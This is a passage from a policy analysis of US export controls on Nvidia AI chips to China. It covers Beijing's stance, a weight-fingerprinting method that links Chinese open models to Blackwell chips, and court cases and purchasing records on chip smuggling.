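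Another argument for freer sales is that controls on China keep growing into controls on everyone else, including allies. Mueller writes that the United States can't use chips as a chokepoint "without dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy into the controls". The history since 2022 fits this fairly well, since controls that began with two kinds of chip now reach foreign subsidiaries and rentals. A Japanese cloud company that has never sold anything to China may now have to find out who ultimately owns its customers. The Commerce Department made a similar complaint when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

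This argument depends on whether these burdens lead foreign buyers to choose other suppliers. For now they have few alternatives, since Huawei can hardly meet demand in China. Nvidia could therefore lose few orders for years, even if the rules annoy many governments, and then lose many once Chinese chips become plentiful.

### Beijing's position

China's government objects to the controls and also restricts imports of the chips they cover. Its foreign ministry has for years accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far and of politicizing trade and technology. State media repeat the charge. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts said American officials had wanted tighter controls long before Huang resigned and were using the scandal as a pretext. People's Daily Online's *America's tech blockade is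 backfiring* (2026) called Huang's Senate hearing "institutionalized loyalty theater".

Mueller notes that Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In an August 2026 filing, Nvidia said the Chinese government had "restricted" sales of H200s that Washington had already licensed. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia could not sell all the H200s its licenses covered, and that it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its fiscal year.

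Beijing's objections to the export controls and its restrictions on chip imports are compatible because they serve different purposes. The objections are meant to get Washington to loosen the controls, or at least to make the controls look illegitimate to the countries Washington needs to help enforce them. The import restrictions are meant to guarantee customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and to keep China from relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Beijing seems to want its companies to be able to buy American chips, but only as many as suit its plans, and only until Chinese chips are good enough.

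China's refusal of licensed chips weakens the case for freer sales in two ways. A government that turns chips away is hard to make dependent on them, and Beijing is partly responsible for Huawei's protected market. Mueller argues instead that cutting willing Chinese customers off from the best chips only helps the Communist Party reach the self-sufficiency it wants, and he points to the $47 billion chip investment fund that China launched in May 2024. But that fund is the third of its kind, and the first dates from 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. It would help settle the matter to know how much Chinese companies would buy if Washington allowed the sales and Beijing didn't interfere. The H200 hasn't provided a clean test, because both governments have interfered with the trade.

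### Whether leaks call for more sales or better enforcement

Most members of Congress who have spoken about the leaks want to stop them. When Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a model on smuggled Blackwells, Representative Bill Huizenga treated it as a law enforcement problem (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott opened the December hearing by saying "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Some of Trump's cabinet also lean this way. In PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026), the Treasury Secretary blames the leaks on the Commerce Secretary's management rather than on the policy.

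Mueller responds that better enforcement always expands. Stopping smugglers means watching Malaysian resellers, then cloud companies, then the cloud companies' customers, and each step adds to the burden on allies and American exporters. Supporters of the controls can reply that the government has barely tried to enforce them, given how few people it has working on enforcement.

Smuggling would be an argument for legal sales if legal chips replaced smuggled ones. Suppose a Chinese developer smuggles in 10,000 Blackwells a year, and Washington then licenses 10,000 H200s for it. If the developer buys the H200s and stops smuggling, it ends up with weaker chips, Nvidia gets paid and the US government knows roughly where the chips went. If it buys the H200s and keeps smuggling, it has twice as many chips. The second outcome seems more likely as long as the licensed chips are a generation behind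 the smuggled ones, because smuggling is still the only way to get Blackwells into China. To fully undercut the smugglers, Washington would have to let China buy the best US chips, and the White House says it won't. Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, pointed out to Congress in January that the administration's published policy calls for denying adversaries advanced computing power.

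Huang argues for chip sales by pointing to Huawei and the spread of American technology, and he was already doing so when he still denied that there were any leaks. Even he doesn't argue that the leaks are a reason to sell more. In his December testimony, he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership between industry and government to fight it.

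## Whether Chinese developers used restricted chips

DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3, its December 2024 model, on 2,048 H800s. These chips are now restricted, but Chinese companies could buy them legally for much of 2023, so the disclosure doesn't show that DeepSeek got them illegally. The dispute is about whether Chinese developers used Blackwells, which have needed a license from the start. Nobody has reported a license for China, so a Chinese developer that used Blackwells must have rented them, bought them abroad or received smuggled ones.

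Until November 2026, the evidence on Blackwells consisted of allegations by American officials and journalists. A technical analysis of the models themselves has since added much stronger evidence, but for a narrower claim, because it identifies only the chip on which a developer created a model's starting values.

### Developers' disclosures

Developers who publish a model's weights usually publish documents with them, and a few name the chips they used. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) searched the documents for about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, and no sign of any particular hardware for at least 40 percent. It counted a mention of Nvidia's CUDA software as a sign of Nvidia hardware, so its count doesn't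 separate an H800 from a B300, which is the distinction that matters here.

A developer's silence about its chips is weak evidence that it used restricted ones. Ríos and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose which chips trained which model either. Chinese developers have further reasons to keep quiet, since disclosing that they used Nvidia's Blackwell chips would invite an American investigation and might annoy Beijing, which wants them to buy Chinese chips. They also say little about using Huawei's chips, although Beijing would presumably welcome that disclosure. Ríos and colleagues found Huawei chips in the training documents of only one notable developer, Zhipu AI. The press has reported that DeepSeek trained V4, its April 2026 model, on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek's own documents don't mention training on Huawei chips.

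The disclosures are therefore believable about the chips they list, but they reveal little about any chips developers left out. A company loses nothing by admitting to H800s it could have bought legally.

### What American officials have said

On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, and said the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

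Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticized the "expansive use of export controls" but did not say whether the claim was true. Two months earlier, the news site The Information had reported that DeepSeek was building the model with thousands of smuggled chips. Nvidia told the site that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

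An anonymous claim without published evidence deserves some caution, especially because Washington was then debating whether to let Chinese companies buy H200s. Two former Biden administration officials used the story in that debate the same day. But the official was specific about the chip, the place and the model, which makes the claim easier to disprove.

In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar accusation under his own name, saying that Moonshot had broken the export rules. According to Stan, he wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the government alleged both purchases and rentals. Moonshot did not respond to a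 request for comment, and Jensen Huang disagreed with the accusation.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying an American model. China rejected the accusations and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In that reply, China didn't specify which chips Moonshot used. By the summer, two officials had made fairly detailed claims that nobody had denied in detail and outsiders could not check.

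### How a model's weights can identify a chip

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* gave outsiders a way to check whether Chinese developers had used restricted chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published it on November 12, 2026. He used only the model weights that the developers had put online.

The method relies on how a new model's billions of weights get their starting values just before training. Software computes these values from a single number, called the seed. They look random, but the same seed on the same system always gives the same values, which lets engineers rerun an experiment from the same starting point.

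Filling in billions of values one by one would be slow, so the chip divides the job among a very large number of workers, called threads, that run at the same time. In PyTorch, the software that DePue examined, a large job uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores. (Nvidia calls these cores streaming multiprocessors, and they are much bigger than the cores of an ordinary processor.) Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the counts:

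| Chips | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (the faster version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The number of threads determines where each value ends up. Owen compares the threads to a team of writers filling a row of boxes, each using a private list of numbers. With 48 writers, the first writer fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. With 40 writers, the first writer fills boxes 1, 41 and 81, and the ninth writer puts a different number in box 49. The lists are the same in both cases, but nearly every box ends up with a different number. Someone who knew the lists could work out from the boxes how many writers there had been.

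Training then changes most of the values, but not all of them. A language model keeps a row of numbers for every word fragment or symbol in its vocabulary. Some of those symbols never occur in the training data, so their rows stay almost exactly as they were at the start. Most other weights change a great deal but keep a very slight resemblance to their starting values, which a computer can detect by comparing enough weights at once.

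Other researchers have found that traces of a model's starting values survive training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports an experiment in which models started from different seeds could still be matched, after training, to the versions they had started from. The experiment identified the starting values rather than the chip, but DePue's method would not work if training erased those traces.

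To identify the chip, DePue had a program try about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout. The program generated the starting values each combination would have produced and measured how well they matched the published weights. He then tested the best combination, unchanged, on weights he had kept out of the search.

In *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, Antipov (2026) also describes running the test on real chips for two of the models. A B300 running ordinary PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost perfectly, 445 of them bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. A GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

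*The Sherlock Holmes of Science Sleuths?* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) recounts how an anonymous commenter had used a similar idea a month earlier on a brain-imaging paper. The commenter ran a particular random-number generator and got almost exactly the paper's data, in the same order. Both matches are persuasive because they are so detailed.

### Whether the matches could be luck

Anyone who tries six trillion combinations will find some that seem to fit. There is a simple way to estimate how good the best accidental fit should be.

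Statisticians measure such a fit in sigmas, or standard deviations, which give its distance from what chance produces on average. Suppose that the scores of wrong combinations follow a bell curve. The chance that any one of them exceeds *x* sigma is then roughly e^(−x²/2). Out of N combinations, about N × e^(−x²/2) will exceed *x*. This number falls to one, meaning that only the single luckiest combination gets that far, when

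x = √(2 ln N)

With N at 6 × 10¹², ln N is about 29.4, so *x* is the square root of 58.8, or 7.7. A more exact calculation gives 7.3. Unemployment Labs puts the figure at about 8, which is slightly cautious.

The best matches for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma. By the same formula, a search would have to try about 10⁵²¹ combinations to find a 49-sigma match by chance. Even the weakest individual test that DePue reports reaches 20 sigma, which would take about 10⁸⁷ combinations.

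Figures this large are less surprising than they seem, because the number of sigmas grows with the amount of data. In a standard test, that number is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of values. A correlation of 0.01, too weak to see on a chart, comes to 49 sigma with 24 million values, and large models have many billions of values.

The figures rule out a chance match, but the conclusion would still be wrong if something other than the number of cores produced the same layout.

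### Checks against known hardware

DePue's main protection against such a mistake was to test his method on 24 models whose developers have said which hardware they used. Its results matched what the developers said every time. For one of these models, Nemotron-3 Ultra, Nvidia said it used the GB200 in one phase of training, and the method found 152 cores, the same number as for Kimi K3.

Twenty-four checks is a decent number but not a large one. A method that misread one model in eight would still get all 24 right about 4 percent of the time. The test on real chips also covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which makes an error about those two models much less likely.

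DePue found one other chip that can produce the Blackwell layouts. The MI300X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, has more cores than a Blackwell, but an engineer can set it to use just 148 or 152 of them. DePue distinguished between the two makers' chips using a calculation for which they give slightly different results. According to Owen, the results would differ for 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of those values and AMD's for none.

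The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue thinks it very unlikely that these used AMD chips, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious benefit. The AMD chip also needs a license for export to China, so if one of the five developers did use it, DePue would be wrong about the brand but still right that the developer had used a restricted chip.

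### Which models match Blackwell

| Developer | Models that match Hopper | Models that match Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026): B200 or B300; V4-Pro (April 2026): GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025), Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026): GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026): B200 or B300 |
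| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026): GB200 or GB300 |

All four developers appear to have switched from Hopper to Blackwell within about six months of each other. The six Blackwell models probably come from five separate training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with extra training.

The results fit what the officials had said. The model the official described in February was presumably V4, and both versions of it match Blackwell. Kratsios said that Moonshot had used GB300s, and K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, not the B200 or B300. This makes both officials more credible on the chips, though it can't confirm what they said about Inner Mongolia or Thailand. If DeepSeek tried to remove signs of American chips, as the official expected, some remained.

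DeepSeek also seems to have used two different kinds of Blackwell system, one for each version of V4. Moonshot may have done so too. The evidence is Kimi K2.7-Code, a model it posted six weeks before K3. Nearly all of K2.7-Code matches Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot most likely took an older model that it had started on Hopper chips and added a new component on a Blackwell machine.

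K2.7-Code also illustrates a weakness in the method. A match identifies the chip on which a developer first created a set of weights, even if it later trained those weights on another chip. According to Unemployment Labs, the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. But if one of those companies took a model it had started on H800s in 2023 and trained it further on Blackwells, the model would still match Hopper. The Hopper results are therefore weak evidence that a company had no Blackwells. They also don't show which Hopper chip a company used, because the H800, the H200 and the faster H100 all have 132 cores, so a match could come from lawfully bought H800s or smuggled H100s.

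DePue found no trace of Nvidia chips in LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed specifically for AI. DePue's finding is consistent with that claim but could have other causes.

### How many chips the developers needed

DePue also estimated how many Blackwells each training run would have taken. The estimate starts from a common rule of thumb for the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

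operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one piece of text, a small fraction of the total in many recent models. Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. To estimate how many chips the operations required, he assumed that the developer achieved 35 percent of each chip's maximum speed and that training took two to three months (six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash).

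DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test of the rule because DeepSeek published the real numbers. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the same as an H100, and 35 percent of that is 346 trillion. At that rate, the job would take 2.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million, so the rule's estimate is about 5 percent too low. On 2,048 chips, the reported total is about 57 days. For a run of that length, the rule gives about 1,930 chips, and DePue's own version of the calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500.

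His estimates for the newer models are these:

| Model | Lowest and highest plausible number of Blackwells | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 to 8,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 to 6,000 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 to 6,500 | 1,100 to 1,650 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 to 4,500 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 to 2,000 | 500 to 600 |

The good result for V3 shows that the arithmetic works when the inputs are right, but several inputs for the newer models are guesses. DeepSeek disclosed how many tokens it used, but DePue had to estimate the number for the others, according to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*. If Moonshot used twice as much data as he thinks, it needed twice as many chips, or the same number for twice as long. The calculation also assumes that the developers trained each model entirely on the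 kind of chip they started with.

DePue seems to have revised the figures soon after publication. Four days later, Antipov estimated about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The best estimates in the table total between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. DePue has little confidence in the numbers, and it is probably safest to conclude only that each run used between several hundred and several thousand chips.

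He also estimated the clusters' cost at about $70,000 per chip, a figure based on the cost of ByteDance's data-center project in Malaysia. At that price, the largest cluster in the table would cost $150 million to $200 million, and all five would cost more than $500 million. A company that rented the chips for three months would have paid far less. Clusters of this size are also small by industry standards. Even 3,000 chips would be only a twelfth of the roughly 36,000 in ByteDance's project.

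### Training, location and the law

Creating a model's starting values takes very little time compared with the months of training that follow. A developer could in principle create them on one Blackwell machine and then train the model on thousands of Huawei chips. DePue accepts this, and writes that his findings support the claim that the developers trained on Blackwells but don't prove it.

Creating the starting values on Blackwells and then training on other chips would be unusual, because the program that trains a model normally creates those values as its first step, on the same machines. Five separate runs at four companies match Blackwell, and it is hard to see why all four would use Blackwells for the first few minutes and then switch to slower chips. A mixture of chips is more plausible, particularly for DeepSeek, which trained V4 partly on Huawei chips, according to press reports.

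The analysis can't show that anyone broke the law, because that depends mostly on where the chips were and who owned them, and the weights contain no information about either. For example, a B300 in Malaysia produces the same numbers as one in Inner Mongolia.

Given the dates of the rules, the developers' use of these chips could well have been lawful. The Commerce Department restricted remote access in mid-November 2026 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026), after the developers had started all six models. Before that, renting a Blackwell abroad was generally legal. Buying one through a foreign subsidiary may also have been legal until BIS clarified its rules on May 31, more than a month after DeepSeek had released V4. Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) reports that officials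 worried in June that Chinese companies had bought Blackwells this way.

However, if the official was right that DeepSeek's Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, they almost certainly got there illegally, since nobody has reported a license. The same is true of the servers that Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired, if they are in China. The government has not published any evidence for these claims.

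### Replications and replies

DePue published his code along with sample rows from five models, one of them the older DeepSeek-V3. Anyone can rerun his comparisons, but Jones (2026), in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, points out that this is not an independent replication. A rerun uses the rows DePue picked and the seeds he found. An independent team would download the full models, choose its own rows and repeat the search. It would also need to match his software closely, because the same seed may give different numbers on different PyTorch versions or machines.

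According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings as of November 16. That leaves some doubt, but less than if the claim were based on secret documents, because the weights are public and anyone can rent a B300. If DePue had invented the exact matches for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another researcher could find out fairly cheaply.

DeepSeek and Moonshot could try to refute him too, by publishing records from their training runs if they used Hoppers. Neither answered reporters' questions about the officials' earlier claims. Their silence also proves little, because a company that had rented Blackwells legally might not want to draw the US government's attention to its supplier.

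### Evidence from a model's answers

The method needs a model's weights, and many leading developers don't publish theirs. Researchers can sometimes learn about the hardware from the model's answers instead. Computers round off results, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different chips add in different orders, and the differences build up as a model runs.

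*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) used these differences to identify chips. With full access to the model, the paper's methods identified which of several chips was running it 83.9 to 100 percent of the time. With only the model's inputs and outputs, they were at best about three times as accurate as random guessing.

The method identifies the chip a model is running on when it answers questions, which may not be the chip it was trained on. DeepSeek reportedly runs V4 for its customers on Huawei chips. A test of V4's answers might therefore indicate Huawei chips while a test of its weights indicates Nvidia chips, and both results could be correct.

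A model's answers also don't seem to preserve much about its starting weights. For *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models that differed only in their starting weights and tried to tell them apart by the text they wrote. The influence of the starting weights was clear early in training but faded as training continued. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders would probably have to rely on officials, leaks and shipping records to learn whether its developer used restricted chips.

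### Whether developers can hide the traces

Now that the method is public, a developer can very likely defeat it. Developers control how they create a model's starting values, and they can alter the weights before release. They can also stop releasing weights, although Chinese developers would then lose much of their open models' popularity abroad.

DePue's results are therefore probably more reliable for the six models he has already examined than similar results will be for later ones. The developers released most of these six models months before they could have known about his method, and they can't do much to disguise them now, because people around the world have already downloaded the weights. A later Chinese model that matches Hopper, or matches nothing, may come from a developer that read his work and hid which chips it used. A match with Blackwell will still be evidence that the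 developer used Blackwell chips, since a Chinese company has little reason to fake that match.

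## How the chips were obtained, and how many

Outsiders can't tell from a model's weights where its developer's chips were, so they have to rely on court records, Chinese purchasing records, officials and unnamed sources to learn whether smugglers brought chips into China.

A guilty plea is the best evidence of how chips were obtained, because the defendant accepts the central facts. An indictment contains only allegations, but prosecutors expect to have to prove them. A purchasing record is good evidence that a Chinese institution bought a chip, though it rarely explains how the chip got there. A named official may be relying on intelligence that nobody else can check. Unnamed sources are the weakest evidence, but some of their claims have held up. The Information reported in December 2024 that smugglers were faking servers' serial numbers to fool inspectors, according to Gregory Allen's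 written testimony to the House science committee. Federal prosecutors alleged much the same in the Super Micro case in March 2026.

### Court records

Smuggling on a large scale seems to have begun after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. That month, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. Industry sources told Allen that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. In November 2026, a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 people charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These are the main cases:

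| Defendants | Charges | Chips and sums | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful export | At least $160 million in H100s and H200s, shipped or ordered | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, in the same investigation | Conspiracy to violate export law (Yuan) and to smuggle (Gong) | Nvidia chips under false labels | Arrested in late 2025 |
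| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, in the Super Micro case | Conspiracy to violate export law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | $2.5 billion in servers, many with B200s | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case |
| Three people named Zheng, Kelly and English | Conspiracy to smuggle | Servers with restricted chips, ordered in the names of Thai companies | Charged in March 2026 |
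| Greg Lui | Three counts, including conspiracy to violate export law | More than $300 million in servers with AI chips | Arrested in October 2026 |

The $160 million figure in Hsu's case, from the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, overstates what reached China. Hsu paid $53 million for chips, and prosecutors think about $50 million worth got through, according to court documents summarized by Covering Katy, a local news site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 chips, or about $28,000 each on the prosecutors' estimate. That is nearly as many as the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3.

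The Super Micro case is much bigger and less settled. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers, then had many of them repacked and sent to China. They allegedly put out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to find. The company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, a figure that press reports often give incorrectly as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors put a value on only one batch that reached China, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that most of the other servers went to China too.

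Sun, whom prosecutors call a "fixer", also admitted to conspiring to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, 2026, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish its size or Liaw's role. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

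The cases have much in common, including buyers that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. In its complaint against Zheng, Kelly and English, the Department of Justice alleges that their conspiracy began in May 2023, before the H800 ban. Lui allegedly shipped his servers in 2023 and 2024 through a company, Earthmade Computer, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that law enforcement stopped some shipments, including ten supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s.

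Court records are much less useful for identifying who ended up with the chips. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. Prosecutors say Yuan and Gong conspired with employees of an unnamed Chinese AI company. Prosecutors do not seem to have publicly tied any of these shipments to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

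### Purchasing records

Chinese universities and public institutes publish many of their contracts. They have little reason to leave out purchases of American chips, because buying them isn't illegal in mainland China, as the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* noted in 2024. The buyers it found included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Hubei Earthquake Administration.

For its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the research group C4ADS reviewed contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. Sellers often put the chips in large orders for many products, which makes them harder for American regulators to spot.

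Some of the buyers are on the Entity List, the US government's blacklist of organizations that need a license to receive American technology. In November 2026, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had recorded purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two with known military ties had done so in the preceding few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026) describes one purchase, in which Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $123,000 for two H200s in October. The chips may have entered China lawfully, because Washington had by then licensed some H200 sales, but the university would still have needed its own license.

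The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply blacklisted buyers. The records didn't show that every contract included Nvidia products, although some tenders specified them by name.

These purchases matter more to the argument about China's military than to the one about its leading AI developers. Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary AI servers, too few to train a leading model. Private companies don't have to publish their contracts, so C4ADS could have missed nearly all of the trade. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) added Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to the Chinese contracts and identified three pathways, including the university purchases, by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users.

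Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, covered an investigation that September which put sales to China in the billions of dollars, at least a thousand times the value of the university purchases. That scale is believable, given that prosecutors allege $2.5 billion in orders in the Super Micro case alone. But the total doesn't separate chips smuggled into China from any that Chinese companies bought and kept abroad.

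### Claims about DeepSeek and Alibaba

The most detailed account of how a leading Chinese developer got smuggled chips comes from unnamed sources. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek's smuggled Blackwells first went into data centers in countries where they were legal, and that after the chips passed inspection, people took the equipment apart and shipped it to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia called this "far-fetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it, but promised to look into any credible tip, according to Alleyne's *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek* (2025).

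The claim now looks less far-fetched. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, smugglers went to similar lengths to get past inspectors, and DeepSeek's V4 models match Blackwell. But DeepSeek may have rented its chips, and no public evidence confirms that anyone took apart a data center for it.

An earlier model, R1, had raised similar suspicions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek had evaded the controls to build it, according to Fortune (2025). That March, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek, but the Singaporean government said only that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that it didn't know their final destination, as Fortune (2025) reported in June.

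Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but chips shipped there brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue. People sometimes cite this gap as further evidence, though it can also arise when a company has its invoices sent to a Singapore office and its servers delivered elsewhere, such as Texas.

US authorities also suspected that chips had reached Alibaba through Thailand, according to ModernAction's *US Investigates Alleged Smuggling of Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), a summary of press reports from May.

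### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company whose main data centers are in Malaysia. It split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, and quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. It bought most of them through an American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. By November 2025, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Thairath Online, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that these imports were worth many thousands of times the company's cash, and that Megaspeed didn't explain where the money came from.

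The suspicion of smuggling rests largely on some 50,000 chips that remain unaccounted for after Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may be in China, but they may also have been in storage or on their way to a data center, or Megaspeed may have sold them lawfully. Epoch AI considers the evidence uncertain enough that its model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

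Investigators are also looking into who owns Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, any supplier aware of that needed a license to sell it restricted chips, even if all the chips stayed in Malaysia.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). In October 2025, Nvidia responded to the New York Times investigation by denying that Megaspeed had ties to China, as Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reported. This seems inconsistent with the joint statement from Commerce and Justice, which says Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department has since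 taken over the criminal investigation, and the statement mentions no charges.

In a letter to Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion". BIS was more careful when it put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS didn't claim in the rule that any diversion occurred. One of the other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

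BIS will by default deny license applications to sell to these companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing covers chips made outside the United States, because BIS left out a footnote it often uses to cover them. BIS replied that its other rules already cover those chips.

### Estimates of the total

Researchers usually count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, because a thousand A100s are much less useful to a developer than a thousand B200s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent value is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. For example, Epoch AI counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out differences in memory and in the links between chips, so it is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is for training.

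Three groups have published estimates, which Epoch AI sets out side by side as numbers of actual chips:

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
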